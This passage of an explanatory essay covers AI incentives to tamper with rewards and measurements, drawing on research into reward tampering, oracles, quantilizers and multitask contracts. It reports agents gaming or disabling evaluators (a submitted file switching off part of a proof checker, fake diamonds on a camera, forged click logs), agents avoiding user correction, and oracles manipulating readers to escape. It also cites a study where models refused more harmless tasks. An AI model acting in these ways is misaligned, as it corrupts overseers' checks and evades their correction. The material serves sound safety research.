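| Log-editing | Both of these, and edit → log accuracy → records → count | Clicks, tastes and log accuracy |

Readers' tastes affect clicks in all three diagrams, so even the order-only ranker would score higher with more excitable readers. But no arrow runs from its decision to their tastes, so it has no reason to try to change them.

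Gaming, such as promoting empty stories with teasing headlines, uses the publisher's intended path through clicks, so the diagram is the same whether the stories are good or bad. Even if the publisher prevents tampering, it still has to choose a good proxy.

Removing the ranker's permission to write to the log deletes the arrow to log accuracy. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deliberately gave a language model write access to its evaluator, and notes that restricting permissions is generally simpler than altering the model's internal representations. But in their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable, since an agent may find a way around most defences. They instead look for objectives under which the agent would gain nothing by tampering.

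### Rocks and diamonds

Their main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there. At each step, the agent receives the reward

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter θ is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the grid. The agent flips a parameter's sign by stepping on its tile. Stepping on the user's tile sets both parameters to the values the user intends. That tile lies on the agent's shortest path to the rocks and diamonds, but the agent can walk around it.

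| Situation | Reward for a diamond | Reward for a rock |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, by mistake | −1 | +1 |
| After a visit to the user | +1 | −1 |
| After a standard agent has tampered | +1 | +1 |

A standard reinforcement learning agent maximizes the rewards it will receive, whichever reward function produces them. It therefore sets both parameters to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. To do this, it only has to flip the diamond parameter if it avoids the user, or the rock parameter if it passes the user. A correction from the user doesn't help, because the agent can undo half of it a few steps later. In the diagram, the incentive is the path from the action through the reward parameters to the reward, which bypasses the rocks and diamonds.

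One remedy is current-reward optimization, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent predicts future states of the world but scores them all with the reward function it has now. If S is the state and k the present step, the objective changes from

R(Sₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; θₖ₊₂) + …

to

R(Sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + …

Flipping a parameter no longer makes a future pile of diamonds look better to the agent making the plan. But it changes what the agent will do later, because at each step the agent uses whatever parameters it has at that step. The agent's incentives depend on whether it takes this into account.

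Suppose the agent values rocks at the start and foresees that after a visit to the user it would gather diamonds and clear the rocks away. Its present reward function gives that future a low score, so the agent walks around the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone and gathers rocks. The path in the diagram runs from its action through the reward parameters to its later action, and from there to the state and the reward. Avoiding the user doesn't inflate the agent's reward, but it protects a mistaken reward function, and Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering too.

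The other version plans as if its current reward function would also determine all its later actions. A change of parameters has no consequences in such a plan, so the agent has no reason to cause or prevent one. It takes the shortest route to gather rocks, which crosses the user's tile. From the next step, it plans with the corrected parameters and gathers diamonds, as intended.

This success depends on the layout. If the user stood in a far corner, the second agent would continue gathering rocks, because it accepts correction but has no reason to seek it. The first agent may be preferable where accidental damage to the reward function is a bigger danger than a mistake in it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the choice of learning algorithm may determine which agent a developer gets. Q-learning, which values an action by assuming the best possible actions will follow, may naturally ignore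 changes to the reward function. Some variants of SARSA, which values an action by what the agent will actually do next, may naturally take those changes into account when planning.

These results require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force at the time. A reward function that gave extra reward for being left unchanged would give either agent a reason to protect it. For the agent that plans around changes, the results also require that the reward function carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, this agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

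### Agents that seek correction

Two other designs give the agent a reason to visit the user. In one, direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it. No arrow leads from the agent's actions to the intended function, so the agent cannot tamper with it. The agent can influence the evidence, but the evidence affects its reward only by guiding its later actions, so its only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. In the grid, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. If the grid also contained a source of corrections that the agent knew to be unreliable, the agent would disregard those corrections.

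Designers must specify how the evidence relates to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so cannot learn the relationship from data. If the designers get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. A common assumption is that users pursue their goals more or less rationally, but this doesn't hold for feedback that the agent has corrupted. An incentive to gather information can also be harmful in itself. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about their preferences.

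The second design uses a counterfactual reward. The agent works out which reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and maximizes that function. Nothing it does now can alter what would have happened under the safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can infer that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

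With this design, nobody has to specify how evidence relates to the intended reward, but the agent needs a model of the user that holds in both the real and the hypothetical world. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the hypothetical world. Suppose the news page's safe policy is to keep running January's mix of stories, and in April the publisher complains that there are too many celebrity stories. The publisher would not have complained under the safe policy, so the ranker may disregard the complaint.

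Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the designs. The agent would learn the intended reward but be indifferent to changes in the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace it with a process that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

### Tampering with what the reward function sees

Under current-reward optimization, the log-editing ranker would have no reason to rewrite the midnight script, because it would judge every plan by the existing script. But that script gives a very high score to a log with a million fake clicks, so an agent can leave its reward function intact and still tamper with the information that function receives.

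A second version of the grid shows this. The agent and the reward function share a camera that covers only four tiles, above and to the right of the agent. The reward is the number of diamonds visible in the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the lens. A standard agent covers all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then goes to the goal area.

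Sharing the camera reduces this incentive, because an agent that covers the lens also loses its own view. The news page's ranker faces a similar drawback if it learns readers' preferences from the log that it falsifies. A separate, clean copy of the log would remove this drawback and strengthen the ranker's incentive to forge the official one.

In principle, a reward based on the agent's whole history of actions and observations can solve the problem. In the grid, the agent could receive reward only for moving up once, moving right once and then stopping, which is the best way to gather the diamond. Such a reward exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But a designer who knew that policy could program it directly, so a useful reward must distinguish success from failure without prescribing each step. History-based rewards also can't prevent the agent from replacing the reward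 function, because the original function no longer penalizes the agent after it has been replaced.

Another solution, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to reward the agent according to its beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens doesn't believe there is another diamond in the goal area. Similarly, a ranker that has added a million lines to the log can predict that no reader made those clicks, and its reward would depend on how many real clicks it believes there were.

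The reward function then has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One predictive model might represent 90 percent confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If further training changed the first model into the second, an unchanged reward function would reward the opposite outcome. An agent that plans around such changes may try to prevent updates to its predictive model, while one that ignores them has no reason to, provided that the model is private.

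The agent also needs a reason to track the true state of the world. In the grid, adding a fifth fake picture clears the lens, so a model that predicts future observations has to remember where the real diamonds are. If the ranker only ever saw the falsified log, predicting its observations would not require representing real clicks separately from fake ones. A reward based on the ranker's beliefs would then be no better than a reward based on the log.

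### Removing one path and keeping the others

These remedies block the path through the reward process, and designers can block a path through readers' tastes in the same way. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world delicate if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately manipulating it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are one example. The paper proposes scoring an action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

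In the earlier example with 110 and 100 clicks, the publisher could score both schedules using the tastes readers would have after the ordinary schedule. The celebrity schedule would then score 95 and the ordinary schedule 100, so the ranker would choose the ordinary one.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it. A standard agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. The objective keeps the agent from using the person's position as a means to its end, without making it avoid every situation in which the person has moved.

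Several older proposals fit the same pattern. Current-reward optimization holds the reward function at its present value, and the counterfactual reward uses a default policy. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) tests another variant, in which the agent asks for feedback on an action other than the one it takes. If taking an action corrupts the feedback, the corrupted feedback will then usually concern a different action. The paper compares this variant with asking about the action taken, to see whether the separation matters or whether short-sighted training is enough.

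Path-specific objectives are hard to calculate. When effects last more than one step, experiments in the real environment generally can't show how much of an effect runs through each path, so designers need a simulator or additional causal assumptions.

The method also protects people only if a system with no reason to influence them does them little harm by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, where users become more interested in whatever they see. The new objective slowed the change in users' interests without noticeably reducing accuracy. But their interests still changed, and they changed somewhat even when recommendations were random. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, reduced the change at first but increased it by the end of training, because the recommender became more accurate and showed users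 the same topics more often.

### Who draws the arrows

Any conclusion drawn from a causal diagram depends on the diagram being correct. *Agent Incentives* proposes a remedy for manipulative recommenders that looks simple in a diagram. Designers reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, instead of for real clicks, which removes the path through the user's changed opinions.

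*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that this diagram fits both a safe system and an unsafe one. If engineers train the user model on ordinary click data, its predictions already include the effects of earlier recommendations on users. The recommender can then learn to exploit those effects even though it never receives a reward for a real click. *Agent Incentives* warns about this and suggests the safe version, which trains the model to predict clicks on each post shown by itself.

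Paul Christiano raised a similar problem in 2019 about actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. If the critic is drawn as the only agent, with the accuracy of its predictions as its utility, the diagram shows no incentive for the critic to influence the world or the reward, although the system as a whole plainly tries to influence both. Drawing the actor and critic as a single agent that maximizes reward reveals the incentive.

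Kenton and colleagues propose finding the decisions and utilities by experiment instead of assuming them. They define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese has a 90 percent chance of being on the right. If the experimenters repeatedly put the cheese on the left instead, the mouse learns to go left. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

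Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for recommenders is the same kind of experiment, since it compares what a system learns with and without an effect on users' tastes. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct diagram, but only under strong assumptions, including that every agent acts optimally after every change.

Experiments also don't determine which part of the world counts as the reward process. In the grid, stepping on the parameter tiles counts as tampering only because the designers interpret those tiles as the reward function. Whether an input has been tampered with also depends on the designers' interpretation. A camera with a picture taped in front of it still accurately shows what is in front of it, so the designers have to specify that the camera is there to show diamonds, and how far its view may vary before a change counts as tampering.

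People drawing a causal diagram of a software system may miss the arrow that matters. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to submit a mathematical proof to an automatic checker. The submitted file included a setting that turned off part of the check, so an invalid proof got full marks. Isolating the checker did not help, because the agent reached it through the file it had to submit. A diagram with a single arrow from "proof" to "score" would not have distinguished proving the theorem from disabling part of the check.

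Language models can now draw such diagrams themselves. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, had models draw a causal influence diagram of each task, consult it before acting and revise it as they learned more. On 4,050 tests involving harmful code, GPT-4o refused 47 percent of requests with this method, 31 percent when its instructions stressed safety and 18 percent with a basic prompt. In everyday phone tasks, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed up to 14 percent fewer of the harmless tasks with the method, mainly because they stopped to ask for consent before reading messages.

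The software in this experiment checked the diagrams for loops and disconnected nodes, but it couldn't check whether the arrows were correct. The diagrams also served a different purpose from those of Everitt and colleagues. In one example, the utilities are helpfulness and safety, the things the model should care about. Such a diagram can remind a model of the consequences of its actions, but it doesn't show which behaviour its training rewarded.

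### When a trained system departs from the diagram

Even a correct diagram describes what an ideal optimizer would have reason to do, and training may not produce such an optimizer. Kenton and colleagues illustrate part of the problem with a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Under their definition, the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its design process. The same generally holds for reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts to what gets rewarded but the finished policy no longer changes. An incentive in the diagram therefore applies primarily to the training process.

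A model can have an incentive to do something and still not learn to do it, as an accident in the MONA experiments showed. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty by mistake, which rewarded the model for mentioning an applicant's nationality. Under ordinary training, the model still only hinted at nationality instead of stating it openly. The researchers think it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, so it rarely tried the behaviour that would have been rewarded.

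Conversely, a system can pursue something that its training never specifically rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model trained with MONA might still carry out a multi-step hack if it had acquired from another source a character inclined to do so.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, show that even perfect feedback doesn't remove this gap. They consider a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about these but have no measurement of sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training reward.

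Training could produce an honest system that reports its best estimate of everything, including sunshine, or a system that gives whatever answer the evaluators would judge to be true. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both systems can earn full reward, and they may differ only later, when the evaluators can be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system.

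## Whether choosing from a rich enough set is already intervening

The order-only ranker can't alter the click log because its options are only orderings of ten finished headlines. If the publisher also lets it write the headlines, it still only returns text, and the publisher may still describe it as choosing from a set. But a headline of 60 characters, each one of 30 symbols, can take about 4 × 10⁸⁸ forms. One might frighten readers into checking the page every hour, and another might contain a string that the midnight script misreads as a command to count every click twice. By picking the text with the highest count, the ranker could change the log in ways that previously required write access.

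Researchers disagree about whether choosing from a rich enough set of options is already a form of intervention. Some argue that when the options are plans, programs or texts, the best-scoring one may work by acting on whoever reads, runs or grades it. Others reply that if a search applies a fixed rule to each option, regardless of what its answer will cause, it has no aim beyond that rule.

### Selected options that act

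Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a hypothetical device that only selects among outcomes. The device, called the outcome pump, has no beliefs, wishes or plans. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time with a probability that depends on what happens. If it resets 99 percent of the time when a coin lands heads and 1 percent of the time when it lands tails, the odds of tails go from even to 99 to 1.

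A user whose mother is inside a burning building sets the pump to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body a great distance. The pump also has a Regret Button, and the pump almost always resets any future in which the user presses it. But a falling beam crushes the user before they can reach the button. The button was the user's only way to report a bad result, and the pump selected a future in which they never pressed it.

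Yudkowsky is mainly writing about how much information it takes to specify human values, and he stressed in a note added in 2024 that the pump is not an AI. His example also shows that pure selection can have unlimited reach if each option is an entire future, including the user and the button. A program that returns a text has less reach, because the text's effects depend on what people and machines do with it.

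Even so, a text can change what its reader does. In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”, if we taboo the words?*, an online discussion, one participant imagined a system that looks for the cheapest cure for a disease. It returns a report so horrifying that the patient who reads it commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. Another participant replied that a tool would choose its answer separately from how it presents the answer, so it might recommend a terrible cure but would not word the report to affect the reader.

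*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) gives an example in which the wording does not matter. A user asks an imaginary language model with no goals and no memory between questions how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it returns a short script that asks the same model for ideas, has the model write code for each idea, and runs the code. The script is a simple agent, although the model was only giving a good answer. *Tools want to become agents* argues more generally that the best plan uses the most effective resources its user controls, and that the AI itself is one of them.

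In the story, the user reads the script and doesn't run it. Running it could do a lot of damage, but that damage would not raise the model's score for an answer it had already given. Running the script would therefore intervene on the world but not on the measurement. Whether a search would choose an option because of its effects depends on how the search scores options.

### Searching for the grader's mistakes

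In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner criticized a common design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. Suppose designers who want diamonds build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan would produce, and train the actor to find the plan with the highest rating. If the grader would rate some useless plan above every plan that really produces diamonds, the actor does its job best by choosing the useless one. An actor that does its job perfectly is therefore looking for inputs that fool the grader.

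Turner compares a child who cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work with a child who cares about working hard. Only the first child benefits if his mother misjudges him.

Grading is harder when the set of plans is large. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, and greatly overestimating one of them is enough to mislead the actor. Turner expects the problem to be mild when there are few possible actions. He is about 95 percent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence.

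The argument holds even if the actor doesn't affect the grader. The rating could be a fixed mathematical function, such as the rating Albert Einstein would have given after long thought. Exploiting an error in this function is gaming and an extremal failure of selection, but it doesn't change the function, which rated the plan too highly all along.

With human graders, the same search can lead to tampering. Turner imagines people who spend thousands of years assessing a plan that impairs their thinking as they study it, until they report an enormous number. A rich set of options can thus contain both plans that graders misjudge and plans that alter their judgement, and only plans that alter judgement are interventions.

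Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds themselves. It might think of two or three plans, rate them and carry out the best, but it would try to avoid errors in its ratings instead of seeking them out. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that considering only a few plans doesn't make an agent safe, because the plans aren't random. Some process generated them, so we have to ask what that process selects for.

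Shah also doubted that designers can instil the right values more reliably than they can build a good grader. The mother might end up with a child who values challenging work, takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Designers who mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones during training might produce an agent that values pictures.

Turner answered that values can be somewhat wrong and still lead to good results, whereas a single badly overrated plan can ruin a search for the highest rating. Shah thought an imperfect grader could also be good enough, provided the actor can't exploit its errors. How often the actor can exploit them depends on how rare the exploits are and how the actor searches.

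### Why people turn tools into agents

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could remain a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to follow it or change the settings. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximize some quantity, but the tool summarizes the calculation for the user while the agent takes the action. Since nothing instructs the tool to maximize the effect of its summary, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

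*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that tool AIs will lose out to agent AIs, partly for economic reasons. If human checks take half the time of each high-frequency trading decision, improving the software can at most double the speed, so firms have a strong incentive to remove the person. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are already trying to build agents because their users want them.

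Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better. A system can learn more from the same computation if it chooses which data to study, how long to think about each problem and which experiment to run next. An agent can also act as a tool by only giving answers, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough experience to learn when to do that.

Many of these choices affect only what happens inside the computer. A program that picks its next training image gains no influence over newspaper readers or click logs, although one that runs experiments in the world does gain some. Gwern gives good reasons to expect people to give their tools more influence, but these don't show that a tool already has that influence because it selects among options.

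Google Maps is a harder case for Karnofsky's distinction because just displaying its routes can make congestion worse, as when the quiet route fills up in the earlier traffic service example. Gwern also points out that a summary may leave out a drawback that matters to the user. Because people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, as Gwern notes, the tool's influence can grow without any change to its code.

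### Oracles scored on answers that nobody reads

One way to defend selection is to ensure that an answer's effects on its readers can't improve its score. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) pessimistically assumes a superintelligent oracle that gets the highest possible reward for escaping and has at least one available answer that would lead people to release it. The paper proposes two designs that would still be safe.

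The counterfactual oracle relies on a rare random event called an erasure. If an erasure occurs, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before people read the answer. Its reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity it has to predict, o is its answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. A manipulative answer earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward whenever the answer has readers. The best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two copies of the world, actual and counterfactual. Only the counterfactual copy affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual one.

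Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast stayed hidden, the company's profit was a fixed number from 0 to 25. Publishing the forecast changed the profit to 70 percent of that number plus 60 percent of the forecast. For example, if a company's fixed number was 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct for that company, but the training did not reward the network for finding it. The error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. The design removes the incentive to steer, but it makes forecasts less accurate when people use them.

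The low-bandwidth oracle limits the richness of the options, whereas the counterfactual oracle allows long answers and removes the reward for influencing readers. People read the low-bandwidth oracle's answer before the reward arrives, but it can choose only from a short list of answers that they consider safe, such as the names of companies on a stock exchange. It must also optimize only for its next reward, or it could spread a dangerous message over several harmless answers. Two oracles with 32 safe answers each can produce 1,024 combinations, some of which may be dangerous.

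In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores any connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting. They argue that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the extent that they are consequence-blind, and that several of them together may not be. Suppose two companies each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle makes its forecast for a world where people read the other oracle's forecast but not its own. Each forecast then depends on the other, and the oracles can settle on a self-fulfilling forecast.

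Rubi and Johannes also think consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train for it. In historical data, the oracle's forecasts never affect the outcomes, so an oracle that ignores its influence and one that would use it can fit the data equally well.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues take up this training problem in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a system called Scientist AI. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but its only actions would be to estimate probabilities, and its training would give it no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

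The system would learn from a fixed set of data, with an objective that has a single correct answer to each question, because if several answers were equally correct, a hidden preference could decide between them. It would also treat "someone wrote X" as a different statement from "X is true", so it could learn from what people write without adopting their goals.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call training consequence-invariant if it never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out choosing among saved versions of a predictor by their accuracy after deployment, since the most accurate version might have made the world easier to predict.

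They then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors are small but do not measure them. They reason that a predictor that deliberately hid a serious danger would need to make many coordinated errors, and that nothing in its training would reward those errors.

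The guarantee covers the predictor but not every system that contains it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that the risks could return if people ask the predictor for action plans, because choosing highly probable plans might resemble maximizing a reward. A user could also build an agent by repeatedly asking the predictor what an agent would do next and then doing it.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which a separate program proposes a software patch and the predictor can forecast its consequences. The predictor only returns probabilities, while the program supplies the rich set of options. If the program searches many patches for the one with the lowest predicted harm, it may find the predictor's mistakes, just as Turner's actor finds the grader's. Bengio and colleagues' proof does not cover the safety of such programs.

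### How often a search finds a rare exploit

Suppose one option in a million exploits its evaluator, and every such option gets the top score. The chance that n independent draws include at least one such option is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

| Draws | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 percent |
| 10,000 | 1 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 63 percent |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995 percent |

The figure for 100 draws is the best-of-n bound from earlier, and it applies to each question separately. A service that draws 100 answers to each of a million questions a day would return about 100 exploits a day.

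The same arithmetic supports Shah's reply to Turner. If an agent considers three random plans, the chance that any of them is an exploit is about three in a million. If each plan is instead the highest-rated of a million candidates, the chance is 95 percent. The agent chooses among three plans in both cases, but in the second, almost all of the selection happened before that choice.

These calculations assume blind draws. Bengio and colleagues compare a rare harmful outcome to a needle in a haystack, which a search can find reliably only if something signals that it is getting closer. Suppose an exploit requires 20 yes-or-no choices to all be right. A random draw gets them all right about once in a million tries. If the score rises slightly with each right choice, a search can change one choice at a time, keep the improvements, and find the exploit after at most 20 changes. If the score stays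 flat until all 20 are right, the search has to guess. Counting the options a search examines can therefore greatly underestimate its strength.

### Quantilizers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer as a way to limit the strength of a search. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of options that its designers trust, such as the plans that experienced employees would write. It ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 1 it imitates the employees, and as q approaches 0 it approaches an ordinary maximizer.

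No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. For any cost c that is never negative, this gives

E[c under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) × E[c under the trusted distribution].

The designers don't need to know what the cost is or how to measure it. If the employees' plans cause an average of $5 of hidden damage and q is 1 percent, the quantilizer's plans cause at most $500 on average. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee for every possible cost achieves a higher expected score.

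Suppose a company draws 10,000 plans from this distribution, and one plan in a million is an exploit with the top score. Choosing the top-scoring plan returns an exploit about 1 percent of the time. A quantilizer with q = 1 percent picks at random from the top 100 plans, so it returns an exploit only about 0.01 percent of the time. But it also usually rejects the top-scoring plan when that plan is sound.

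This protection weakens with repeated use. After 10,000 such choices, the chance that at least one is an exploit is again 63 percent. The factors can also multiply if a quantilizer chooses each step of a plan separately. With ten steps and q = 10 percent, choosing this way can make a harmful sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely, while choosing the whole plan at once can make it at most ten times as likely.

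Quantilizers directly address Shah's question about where the plans come from, but their guarantee depends on how safe the distribution they sample from is. A language model's outputs may be less trustworthy than the plans of careful employees, especially if its training has already made exploits more common.

### Three conditions applied to three systems

Choosing from a set also intervenes on the measurement if the set contains an option whose effects can raise its own score and the search can find that option. Three conditions help decide whether this happens.

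If the evaluator scores an option before anyone uses it, the option's later effects can't change that score. But the evaluator may predict those effects and include them in the score. For example, if it simulates the midnight count for a program that would edit the log, the simulated count will reflect the edit. Early scoring therefore helps only if the score excludes such effects.

Whether an option can change the evaluator depends on the kind of evaluator. A text can exploit errors in a reward model with fixed parameters, but it doesn't change those parameters. A persuasive text may change how a person judges both that text and the next one. A program that runs alongside its tests may be able to rewrite them.

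The strength of the search depends on how common exploits are, how many options the search tries, and whether the score guides it towards exploits.

| System | When the evaluator scores an option | Whether an option can change the evaluator | Whether the search can find such an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-item ranker with a fixed model of clicks | Before publication | No | No, because none exists |
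| Best-of-100 chatbot with a fixed reward model | Before the user reads the answer | No, but it can fool the evaluator | No, although it can easily find answers that fool the evaluator |
| Code generator scored by running tests | After the program starts running | Yes, unless the tests are isolated | Yes, if exploits are common enough |

The ten-item ranker searches the most thoroughly of the three, since it can score all 3,628,800 orders. This does not harm the measurement, because no order can change the model of clicks.

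The chatbot chooses from a far richer set, and some of its answers could manipulate the user. Manipulating the user can't raise an answer's score, because the reward model has already scored it. The chatbot may still return a manipulative answer if the reward model overrates the same qualities that influence people. If 5 percent of its draft answers are flattering, 99.4 percent of best-of-100 runs include at least one flattering draft, whereas rare exploits seldom turn up in 100 draws.

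The classification changes if the user reads several drafts and picks a favourite, because the user is then the evaluator and a draft can win by changing the user's mind. Something similar happens more slowly if the company retrains the reward model on users' ratings, since the way answers affect users then influences later scores.

The code generator is most like the log-editing ranker. A program can overwrite the expected results or make the testing software report success, so just running a candidate can tamper with the measurement. If one program in a thousand does this, a set of a thousand candidates has a 63 percent chance of including at least one.

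Running each candidate on a separate machine, and keeping the tests and the score out of its reach, would prevent this, but a program could still game the tests by giving correct answers only for the test inputs. Checking programs without running them can also be unsafe. In the *BenchShield* example, an agent disabled part of a proof checker through the file it submitted.

Even with a secure evaluator, the winning program can do harm once people use it, as the paperclip script might have done. When tests are isolated, the search doesn't favour programs for their effects outside the test, but the tests don't detect those effects either. Someone still has to work out what the program will do before running it.

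## Gaming the rules and falsifying the records in human organizations

A teacher whose pupils sit a standardized test can drill the kinds of question that usually come up or alter the answer sheets afterwards, just as a program can either game its tests or overwrite them. Researchers and official investigators have documented both kinds of behaviour in schools, hospitals and police forces, often within the same organization.

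### Paying for the part that can be measured

The standard economic account of the milder behaviour comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. An employer hires someone who divides effort among several tasks. The efforts t₁, t₂ and so on are worth B(t) to the employer and cost the worker C(t). The employer can't observe effort directly, only a noisy measurement x, and pays a wage of

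αx + β,

where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus per measured point. The worker chooses the efforts that maximize the expected wage minus C(t). Most workers also dislike pay that depends on luck, so the best contract maximizes

B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ²,

where r is the worker's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If there is only one task and the measurement is perfect, the employer should pay the worker the full value of each extra unit of effort.

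A second task can reverse this advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a teacher who teaches basic skills (t₁), which a test measures, and higher-order thinking (t₂), which no test measures. The best bonus for basic skills is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, and the double subscripts mark second derivatives of the cost. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort on thinking skills the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills.

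Suppose this ratio is one half and the test measures basic skills perfectly, so σ² is zero. If an extra hour on either task is worth 1, the best bonus is 0.5. If an extra hour on thinking skills is worth 2 instead, the best bonus is zero. If it is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, which would mean paying teachers for lower scores. Since teachers can lower scores without effort, the school does best to pay no bonus. A more accurate test of basic skills would not change this, because the example already assumes a perfect one.

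The formula assumes that teachers put some effort into thinking skills without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom generally suppose that people enjoy work up to a point, and that up to that point they will divide their time as the employer asks, so a flat wage can be the best contract. For example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. If the builder can shift attention freely between the two, any bonus for finishing on time leads the builder to stop attending to details. The employer can also split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

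In the same model, falsification is one more activity, which raises the measurement but is worth nothing to the employer. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the manipulation of accounting figures, and Wang and Huang's economic model includes AI agents that degrade their own evaluation. In such a model, drilling pupils and altering their answers differ only in how much they burden the teacher and how much they benefit the school. The model can explain why many teachers drill pupils and few alter answers only if the burden includes guilt and the risk of punishment.

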